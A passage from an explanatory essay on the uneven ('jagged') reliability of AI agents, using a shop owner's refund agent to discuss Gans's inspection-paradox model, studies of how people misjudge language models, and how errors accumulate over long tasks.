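A setup can also fit one task too closely. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness handmade for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The refund agent's instructions, order lookup and written returns policy are also tailored to its task. They may explain some of its success, but they won't help it negotiate with a supplier.

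### Whether the frontier has become smoother

A model can close a gap because it has become better in general or because its developer has worked on that gap, and the difference matters when extrapolating to other tasks. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public, which could have allowed targeted training, though there is no evidence that the company trained on the exact games. On Witness, a private collection of similar puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It scored lower than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

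Researchers keep finding new gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July on 85 visual questions, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%. The six models also tended to succeed on different questions. This is weak evidence that replacing one model with another changes where the weak spots are, because the best model got only nine questions right and Fable 5 got three. Like the brand case, the exam concentrates on things that models do badly, so it cannot show how often those things matter in ordinary work.

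The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of AI systems "jagged" and adds that a system may give inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts areas in which AI has overtaken people with others in which people keep a decisive advantage, citing a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects earlier findings of unevenness beyond differences between kinds of task: larger models can do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and accuracy can fall when a model spends more steps on reasoning.

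Other evidence suggests that agents' abilities follow more of a pattern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that several capabilities increasingly improve together, though it still finds reliability on complex real-world tasks insufficient. In a test on realistic workplace tasks, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) found that failures clustered by model capability, with weaker models struggling with fundamentals and stronger ones limited by common-sense reasoning. If that holds generally, an owner could partly predict where a strong agent will fail. But "common-sense reasoning" is a loose label to apply in advance, since it could cover the brand case, a refund dispute with contradictory evidence and most of a contract negotiation.

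The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, says the frontier is jagged because developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check its answers, and the model's abilities rise steeply around those tasks. Mathematics and programming often allow this kind of checking, but it is much harder to check whether a supplier would have accepted a lower price.

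The frontier has clearly moved, but whether it has become smoother depends partly on the measure. Suppose a model fails 40% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and its successor fails 4% and 1%. The frontier looks smoother because the gap in success rates has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 3, but the first kind of task is still four times as likely to fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) finds this kind of proportional improvement in multistep tasks, where recent models have gained mostly by lowering the error rate at each step. To settle the question more generally, researchers would have to test successive models on the same broad set of tasks and compare error rates as well as scores. ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of task, and the visual exam covers only one point in time.

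### Gans's model of uneven knowledge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, shows how a system could improve steadily on average and still surprise its users. Gans treats the system's uneven performance as an information problem, in which users can't see which tasks it does well and which it does badly.

In the model, all tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number. Answers to neighboring tasks are close, and they can differ more the further apart the tasks are. (Formally, the answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the variance of the difference between two points equals the distance between them.)

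The AI system knows the correct answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random along the line. If there are λ known points per unit of length on average, the average gap between them is 1/λ. For a task inside a gap, the system draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off a value. This is the best guess available to it, but the guess gets worse away from the known points. In a gap of length X, at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

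σ² = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals X/4. It averages X/6 over the whole gap, so a gap four times as long has an average error four times as large.

The user gets a benefit of 1 from a perfect answer and loses σ²/q through error. Here q is the error at which using the system is no better than doing without it, so a small q means high stakes. The user may have seen an average score but doesn't know where the known points are, so they can't tell whether today's task lies next to one or in the middle of a long gap.

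### The bridge

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge. The pylons are the known points, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

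If the walker considers an average above 6 metres too risky, the bridge is acceptable by the engineer's figure but not by the walker's own exposure.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A point chosen at random along the bridge is more likely to fall on a long span, simply because long spans take up more of it. The size of the effect depends on how much the spans vary:

average span experienced = average span × (1 + CV²)

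CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their average. For the bridge it is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. When known points lie completely at random, as in Gans's main model, CV is 1 and the gap around a typical task is twice the average gap.

The average error a user meets is then 1/(3λ), whereas giving every gap equal weight would yield 1/(6λ). Gans uses this difference to explain why systems that test well often disappoint their users. If a company's tolerance for error lies between the two figures, it will adopt the system because of its test scores, and its employees will then find that it does more harm than good on their actual work.

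### More knowledge, same shape

Adding a pylon in the middle of each span leaves spans of 1 and 4 metres. The average span halves to 2.5 metres and the walker's average halves to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, adding more randomly placed known points shrinks the gaps between them but doesn't change the spread of the gaps relative to their average.

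Better models are still less dangerous on a fixed task at fixed stakes, because the danger there depends on the absolute error, which has fallen. On the denser bridge, for example, no span is longer than 4 metres, so a walker with a 6-metre limit can cross without looking.

The relative unevenness matters when the user responds to the improvement by raising the stakes. If the known points are random and the user exactly breaks even on average, Gans's formulas put the error above the user's tolerance on about 38% of tasks. If the system's knowledge doubles and the tolerance stays the same, the share drops to about 12%. If the user then takes on work where they can tolerate only half as much error, the share returns to 38%. A shop owner who gave each better version of the agent more valuable work could therefore see unacceptable errors as often as before, and each error would cost more.

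Developers can also look for weak areas and work on them, rather than adding knowledge evenly. The table shows how adding pylons in different places changes ten metres of bridge that starts with one span of each length.

| Change to the bridge | Spans (metres) | Average span | Average span the walker experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Twice as many pylons, spaced in the same pattern | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
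| One pylon in the middle of the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One pylon in the middle of the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last two rows have the same average span, but only the pylon in the long span makes much difference to the walker. Gans proves the general rule that an extra known point helps most in the middle of the longest gap. Whether real systems stay jagged therefore depends on which gaps developers choose to close. A public benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 exposes a long gap and gives every company a reason to close it, but nobody has the same incentive to close a gap in how an agent reads one industry's supply contracts.

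### Learning where the system works

If users knew which tasks an AI agent did reliably, they could use it for those and avoid the others, and the agent would be worth having even if using it without that knowledge were not. In practice, users have to find out which tasks it does well by trying them and checking the results. Gans models this learning much as Soh and colleagues modeled trust, so each checked result also changes what the user believes about similar tasks.

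Users learn an agent's limits slowly when tasks can differ in many ways at once. Suppose each check covers one fifth of the range of each relevant feature. If only the sum of money varies, five well-chosen checks cover the whole range. If language, length, document type, number of parties and clarity of evidence all vary independently, covering every combination takes 5⁵, or 3,125, checks. Users learn much faster in a narrow workflow with fixed templates, such as the standard refunds.

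Gans also derives a formula for the pace of learning and calls it a speed limit. The name is misleading, because the formula sets a maximum on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of checks. This guarantees a minimum amount of progress but doesn't rule out faster learning. The guarantee assumes that the user always tests the task they are least sure about, which few people would do when a failure costs money. The argument for slow learning rests instead on the number of ways tasks can differ.

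The shop owner has done the opposite and checked practically the same task 190 times. Under Gans's assumptions about learning, there is a limit to how much this repetition can teach the owner about other tasks. Suppose the owner starts out equally uncertain about the agent's reliability on refunds and on contracts, and believes the two have a correlation of 0.3. Even checking an unlimited number of refunds would reduce the owner's uncertainty about contracts, measured as variance, by only 0.3², or 9%. With a correlation of 0.6, the reduction would be 36%.

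An owner who cautiously keeps the agent away from contracts sees no results that could change their mind, so they might never find out that a new model handles contracts well. Gans calls this an abstention trap. His version assumes that an update never makes the system worse at anything, so the owner risks only missed opportunities. Opus 5's lower score on one of the Witness games suggests that updates can make a system worse at some tasks, and that even refunds need some fresh checks after an update.

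### Users choose their tasks

The inspection paradox depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line, so that a gap four times as long receives four times as many tasks. Real users decide what to hand over. If a walker can choose where to walk, and spends 90% of the distance on the 2-metre spans, the average span they experience is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 metres

This is well below the engineer's 5 metres, so the paradox has reversed. Common tasks probably also lie near a lot of training material, which would have the same effect. But people may also turn to an AI system with unusual problems they can't solve themselves, which would have the opposite effect. Gans recognizes that workers who have had bad experiences retreat to safe uses. In an appendix, he recommends weighting test results by how often each kind of task occurs in actual use.

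The factor of two compares an even stream of tasks with a test that gives every gap equal weight. Real tests don't exactly match either one, because their designers choose subjects and questions without knowing where a model's gaps are, and some use questions that users have submitted. The factor therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of how far benchmarks overstate reliability.

For the refund agent, the owner's choice of tasks is the more important effect. The owner picked work that looked safe, so the record probably describes one of the agent's better areas. It may be perfectly accurate about refunds. The danger is that the owner will apply the same success rate to work they had sensibly kept out of the record.

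The model is also smoother than the behavior it is meant to explain. Gans begins with systems that answer one prompt correctly and fail on a slightly reworded one. But error changes gradually along his line, so nearly identical tasks always have nearly the same expected error, and identical tasks have exactly the same. That leaves out the inconsistent outputs for identical inputs that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The model also attributes every error to distance from something known. GPT-4 probably failed the brand case for a different reason, since it was given all the necessary information and seems to have weighed it badly. The model explains well why an average score is a poor guide to a particular task, but it can't be used to locate the gaps in a real system.

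### The supplier contract

In Gans's terms, the owner has crossed one short span 200 times and is now considering crossing a part of the bridge they have never seen. Even if the agent's model has an excellent average score on public tests, the owner wouldn't know how long the spans are in that part.

The contract involves several tasks, some more like the refunds than others. Reading the supplier's draft and listing its payment terms is much like reading a returns policy, so the record is some evidence that the agent will do it well. But nothing in the record resembles deciding which concession to ask for, or noticing that the draft leaves out a clause the shop needs.

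Other parts may only look familiar. Suppose the supplier's price list is 8% cheaper than the current one, but an email from three months earlier mentions that the new prices exclude freight. The agent has to use a remark in one document to reinterpret a table in another, as in the brand case. The ten disputed refunds are only slight evidence that it can do this, because the documents settled those cases. If the agent got it wrong, the owner might receive a clear and persuasive memo recommending the more expensive supplier.

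A negotiation might run for weeks, so the agent would also need to remember what happened in each round. Refunds hardly use the system's memory because each one is over in a single short exchange. The refund record is therefore little evidence of how well the agent keeps track of earlier discussions.

So premise 2 is reasonable for reading the draft but unsupported for most of the rest. The owner could easily get better evidence by giving the agent the papers from a past negotiation, without the final contract, in the same setup the agent would use for the new one. The owner already knows where the traps were, and nothing the agent recommends can cost the shop money. The owner would learn more about how the agent handles contracts from one such trial than from the next hundred refunds, though one trial wouldn't establish that the agent is reliable.

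## Harder tasks and human ideas of difficulty

Premise 3 is that the agent's reliability falls little on a harder task, or falls by an amount the owner can predict. The owner can't measure how hard a task is for the agent, so they will probably judge by how hard it would be for a person. A dispute in which a courier's photograph contradicts a building log would take an employee longer than a standard refund, and two employees might well decide it differently. That makes it a hard case for people, but it doesn't establish how often the agent would get it wrong.

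### Upward and downward inferences

An upward inference goes from success on easy tasks to success on harder ones, for example from standard refunds to contradictory disputes. A downward inference goes from success on a hard task to success on easier ones, for example if the owner stopped checking the agent's standard refunds because they saw it resolve a bad dispute.

A person who succeeds at a hard task can usually do easier ones. Many skills build on one another, so a student who can do calculus almost certainly learned arithmetic first. Abilities also tend to go together, so someone who reasons well about one kind of problem probably reasons fairly well about others. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of success at a harder one, even for people, because most adults can add but few can do calculus. In Soh and colleagues' robot experiment, people's trust followed the same pattern.

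A language model learns from text that mixes simple and advanced material, so it may pick up an advanced skill without a simpler one that a person would need first. If that happens often, an agent's success on a hard task doesn't show that it can do easier ones, and how hard people find a task is a poor guide to where the agent needs watching.

### The human generalization function

The founding study of how people make such inferences about language models is by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the human generalization function as

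b(x | x′, f)

which is the chance a person gives model f of answering question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′.

To measure it, the researchers asked online respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed respondents how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects, law and business to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, no one revised their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead to revisions, and gave those pairs more weight in later rounds.

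BERT could also predict fairly well which pairs would change beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the first answer was right. It predicted a change of belief in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. People seem to know that an easy success is little evidence of success on hard tasks, although Vafa and colleagues warn that interpretations of single examples like this do not hold in every case.

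People misjudged what a model could do when they assumed that its skills were related in the way a person's are. After seeing Meta's Llama 2 correctly work out how much of an extra dollar people would spend, respondents became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. Llama 2 also correctly tracked the positions of players in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identically worded question.

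A model can therefore do at least as well as another on every question and still do worse in use. In Vafa and colleagues' illustration, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose users learn the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, but trust the second with all three subjects and ask about each equally often. The first model is then right every time, and the second only two thirds of the time.

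In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, respondents knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which were which. They predicted people's further answers more accurately than those of the AI systems. This suggests that the rules they used fit people better than AI systems, though evidence from only two subjects is limited.

### High thresholds and GPT-4

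Vafa and colleagues then asked which models people could predict best, and whether the answer depended on the cost of a mistake. For each question, let y be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be the person's belief that it would be right. The score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The number α measures how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should hand over a question only if b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for models that fit people's expectations better.

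| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at 50% and worst at 99%, while Alpaca did the opposite. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, which does the most harm where mistakes are most serious.

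The reversal at 99% is tiny, with only 0.013 between the best and worst models, and the researchers give no margins of error. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong in a sample of 500 pairs. The scores imply that, on the questions GPT-4 failed, people's average belief that it would answer correctly was a little over 60%, and the figure for Alpaca was almost the same. Nobody with a belief of 60% would hand over a question at a threshold of 99%, so the score measures how wrong people's beliefs were, weighted by how serious a mistake would be, rather than simulating what they would delegate.

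The beliefs were also BERT's estimates rather than the respondents' own, based only on the two questions and whether the first answer was right. BERT therefore predicts more confidence in a model that answers more first questions correctly, including on questions the model will get wrong. Real users could plausibly become overconfident in this way, but the study modeled beliefs after only one answer, and its models date from 2023 or earlier. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In that model, workers who overrate an AI system cut their own effort too far, and over some range a larger system then lowers the joint output. The model does not show how common overrating is.

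### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, directly tested whether people use human difficulty to predict an AI system's performance. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults online, and defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to ChatGPT, using the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

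ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%. But ChatGPT's success was almost unrelated to how hard people found a problem. It failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody could solve.

Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's success, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. The researchers call this human projection. For every 10 more people in 100 who got a problem wrong, expectations of ChatGPT fell by about 3 percentage points, while a separate group's expectations of a human test-taker fell by nearly 7.

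Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another, very hard one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's regression, a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux note that part of the 13-point difference may come from similarity, since hard problems resemble each other.

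The lack of any relationship between human difficulty and ChatGPT's success may be specific to this test. School problems cover a limited range, and an adult may fail one only because they left school twenty years ago. The participants' reasoning would have been sensible if the test-taker were human, though, and they saw no evidence that it would not work for ChatGPT.

### What 190 easy successes can teach

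In the theory behind this experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people attribute all of an agent's results to a single ability. Under this assumption, a long run of easy successes supports trust on harder tasks if a weaker agent would probably have failed at the easy ones, but it is poor evidence of high ability if almost any agent would have succeeded.

Suppose the shop's agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, with these invented success rates:

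| | Standard refund | Contradictory dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 99.9% | 90% |
| Weak agent | 99.7% | 40% |

Before any evidence, the agent's expected chance of settling a contradictory dispute correctly is 65%, halfway between 90% and 40%. Each standard refund it handles correctly multiplies the odds that it is strong by 99.9 / 99.7, or about 1.002. After 190 such refunds, the odds are about 1.46 to 1, and the expected chance on a dispute has risen only to 70%. A single correctly settled contradictory dispute would multiply the odds by 90 / 40, or 2.25, and by itself raise the expected chance from 65% to about 75%.

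The result changes if a weak agent would sometimes fail at easy work. If a weak agent got 5% of standard refunds wrong, 190 successes in a row would practically rule out that this agent is weak, and its expected chance of handling a dispute correctly would be close to 90%. So a record of easy successes can justify trust in harder work, provided the easy work was hard enough to expose a weak agent. The owner could check this by running an older or cheaper model on the same refunds. If that model also gets all of them right but does badly on past disputes, the owner can't use the record to tell a strong agent from a weak one.

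All of this assumes that the agent that is better at refunds is also better at disputes.

### Using an AI system for everything or nothing

A person who believes that a single ability determines performance on every task will also infer from harder tasks to easier ones. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that such a person tends to use an AI system for everything or nothing, because they take its doing better than people at one task as proof that it will do better at the next.

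In one experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI system, and saw the result of each choice. The AI system succeeded 66% of the time on all problems, while the human succeeded 78% of the time on problems that were easy for people and 23% of the time on problems that were hard for people. So the best policy was to use the AI system only for the hard problems. At the end, participants picked the human or the AI system for each type of problem.

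When the researchers gave the AI system a name and made its answers appear as if typed, 34% of participants chose it for both types. When they presented it as an impersonal black box, 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

Chance probably accounts for some of the mistakes. A participant who tried each option about 15 times on the easy problems would often miss a 12-point difference in success. But both groups faced that difficulty, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also chose the success rates to make over-use likely, so the experiment can't show how common over-use is elsewhere.

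### Whether easy mistakes drive people away

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied 577 US adults and found little sign that an AI system's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. We would expect easy mistakes to put people off more if they judged AI systems by how hard tasks are for humans.

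Participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers had the tool fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to write descriptions of new diagrams for the tool, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.23 after mistakes on easy diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. More mistakes lowered bids, from $0.27 after one to $0.21 after five.

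This conflicts with a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, who showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a reasonable person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others made no sense to a human reader. Of the parents who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) used the chatbot afterwards.

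The experiments differ in what counts as a bad mistake. A failed three-box diagram shows that the tool can fail on a simple task, while baby-food advice in reply to a question about car seats suggests that the system didn't understand the question at all. The diagram experiment may also hide a reaction by averaging bids across new diagrams that were both simple and complex. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and perhaps more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

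Bids are also a rough measure of trust. A participant who had seen nine successes in ten and expected the same would value a try at about $0.45, yet the average bid after one mistake was $0.27. Caution or participants' doubts about their own descriptions must have lowered the bids. In a separate questionnaire, Anthis and colleagues did find that mistakes on easy diagrams reduced people's expectations of AI more than mistakes on hard ones. An exploratory analysis also found lower bids after five mistakes on easy diagrams among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. How hard people find a task seems to affect what they believe about an AI system, but its effect on which tasks they give the system is less certain.

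Other things can influence how people judge a mistake. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), people rated a simulated system that marked pedestrians near railway tracks. Their ratings depended partly on how plausible its misses were to a human viewer, but most strongly on where the pedestrians stood relative to the tracks, even though participants had been told that the system could not take this into account. A shop owner might likewise see a mistake on a large refund as a sign of low ability, even though the agent would have made the same mistake on a small one.

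### Looking for a level without errors

If the downward inference held for AI systems, they would make no mistakes on tasks below some level of difficulty for humans. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) looked for such a level by comparing several families of language models, including successive versions that developers had made larger and trained to follow instructions.

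Questions that were easier for people were also easier for the models. But the larger, better-trained models still made some errors, however easy the questions were. Earlier models often declined to answer, whereas the later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

In the *Nature* study, human difficulty predicted where errors would be more common, but it didn't identify tasks easy enough to leave unchecked. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, makes the stronger claim that performance does not match human perceptions of difficulty. That could suggest that human difficulty is useless as a guide, which Dreyfuss and Raux did find on school mathematics.

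Later models had the same problem in at least some cases. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples from models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the errors occurred, but not how often. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested, among other things, whether models followed word-count instructions. GPT-5 succeeded 96% of the time, but scored 88% on a stricter measure that requires success on ten closely related versions of the same request. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, fell from 83% to 40%.

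Word puzzles show a sharper contrast. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that more than 80% of human solvers found but models nearly always missed. Models missed "illicit" and "loll" 98% of the time, perhaps because of the doubled letters. These words are extreme cases, each from only three puzzles, so they are weak evidence of overall performance. But the visual exam of July 2026 also shows that a task that is easy for people can be very hard for a current model.

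### Measuring difficulty for the AI system itself

Human difficulty may be the wrong scale, but difficulty for an AI system can be measured. The word-count results suggest that this difficulty is fairly stable. If GPT-5's 4% error rate had applied at random to every version of a request, it would have passed all ten versions about 66% of the time. It passed all ten 88% of the time, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain requests.

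Models also seem to have trouble with the same tasks. In the word puzzles, they agreed with one another about which puzzles were difficult more than any of them agreed with people, with an average correlation of 0.46 between models. The comparison is limited because the study measured agreement with people at a different level of detail. Still, one model's failures can give some warning of where another will fail.

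A simple way to use this is to order tests from easy to hard. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from single operations to high-school questions, and looked for the hardest set on which a model scored 100%. This gives a clear stopping point, but only within one subject, and people still chose the order of the sets.

In 2025, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed general scales, a set of 18 rubrics for rating the demands a question makes, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs and how unusual it is. A language model applies the rubrics to each question. The researchers then rated 15 models' abilities on the same scales, using their results on 63 tasks. This let a statistical predictor compare a new question's demands with what a model had managed before. It correctly predicted success or failure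 about 88% of the time for leading models of 2024 such as GPT-4o, and it outperformed methods without the scales, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

This is a serious reply to the idea that AI performance is too jagged to predict. Two disputes that look alike to the owner may place different demands on the agent, and the scales could show which one is beyond its abilities. But 88% may be less impressive than it sounds, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The owner also needs to distinguish a 99% chance of success from a 90% chance, and a predictor can do well overall without reliably making that distinction. The scales were tested on questions with known answers, not on agents that issue payments.

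Asking the agent how hard a case is won't replace such measurements. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models problems from a graduate economics exam, some with a misleading detail added, and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty. The models could pick out the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest hardly tracked whether they solved them. The misleading detail reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems that a model usually solved without it. Accuracy fell most on problems the models had rated as easy.

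### The disputed refund

A contradictory dispute is probably harder for the agent than a standard refund, since errors are often more common on tasks that people find harder. But the owner can't tell from the record whether the agent would settle 95% of such disputes correctly or 60%, so this part of premise 3 remains unsupported.

An agent may also fail at a part of the task that people find easy. An employee would see at once that the courier had photographed number 12 instead of number 21, then spend an hour deciding which document to believe. The agent might easily compare every time and signature in the two documents but misread the number on the door. If the owner checked only the final judgment, because that is the part an employee would find hardest, they would miss the mistake.

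Some disputes have no correct answer. If the photograph and the log are equally credible, the shop has to choose between a generous policy and a strict one. The owner may assume that the agent would make the same choice they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict how GPT-4o would choose for a user in economic problems that involved risk, patience and fairness. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned toward their own choices, and people with more experience of AI were no more accurate. The owner should therefore write down who gets the benefit of the doubt before judging whether the agent decided well.

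The owner can test the rest with old disputes in which the truth later came out, for instance because the parcel turned up. The owner could start with one in which all the documents agree, then add a wrong date, an irrelevant complaint about an earlier order, and finally a photograph that contradicts the log. Running several versions at each step would show where the agent begins to fail, which may not be where the owner expects. The test should include plain cases as well as hard ones. Even if the agent settles every contradictory dispute correctly, the owner would have reason to keep checking some standard refunds.

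## Longer tasks and the accumulation of errors

Premise 3 has to hold for longer tasks as well as harder ones. Whether it holds for the year of accounts depends on how quickly errors accumulate over thousands of easy matches, each with a small chance of error.

### Three hundred days of payments

Suppose the agent reconciles one trading day at a time, and the shop trades on 300 days a year. The agent gets each day right with probability p, whatever happened on the other days, and one wrong day spoils the accounts. The chance of getting n days right is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. With an accuracy of 99.5% per day, the chance of a correct year is

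0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a faultless run drops to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 300 correct steps | Steps at which the chance drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 22% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 693 |
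| 99.99% | 97% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99.5% to 99.9% would barely change the refund results, but it would let the agent complete tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For the same reason, the refund record is little help in predicting how the agent will handle the accounts. Even if a day's payments were exactly as easy as one refund, an agent with 99.5% accuracy would get through 200 refunds without an error more than a third of the time, so the owner can't tell from the record whether the chance of a correct year is 22% or 74%.

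Whether the agent is reliable enough also depends on what the owner counts as failure. At 99.5%, the agent gets an average of one and a half days wrong a year, and there is an 81% chance that it gets no more than two wrong. That may be good enough if an accountant will check the figures, but not if they go straight into a tax return.

### Errors that are not independent

The formula underestimates the chance of success if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. Suppose the agent compares its totals with the bank balance and corrects four out of five wrong days. The error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct year rises from 22% to 74%. The comparison would miss some errors. If two customers each paid $40 and the agent credited each payment to the other customer's invoice, the totals would still match the balance.

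The simple formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from turn to turn, so it is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave seven language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the facts it needed, so it could fail only by executing the plan badly. Almost all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a faultless run. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

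To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the invented answers contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Much larger models did well after a long history of correct answers but still did worse after wrong ones.

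The effect disappeared in models further trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a related test, where models had to add up a whole list at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, which by the simple formula means about one error in 10,000 steps. Current agents usually reason before they act, so the owner has no strong reason to expect self-conditioning in the accounts. The evidence is mixed on how much the effect matters outside such artificial tasks, though the researchers also found it in more realistic tests of agents.

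An agent can also carry an error forward by being consistent. If it decides in January that the courier's weekly rebate counts as sales income, it may book every later rebate the same way. Such errors are easier to find than scattered ones, because a check of almost any week would reveal the problem. For a given average accuracy, clustered errors affect fewer years than randomly spread ones, but each affected year contains more of them.

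### Measuring length in human time

Most long tasks do not divide into countable steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its roughly 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies largely on estimates. Each AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

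METR (2026), in a research note on its own methods, gives the curve that it fits to these results. For a task that takes a person time t,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

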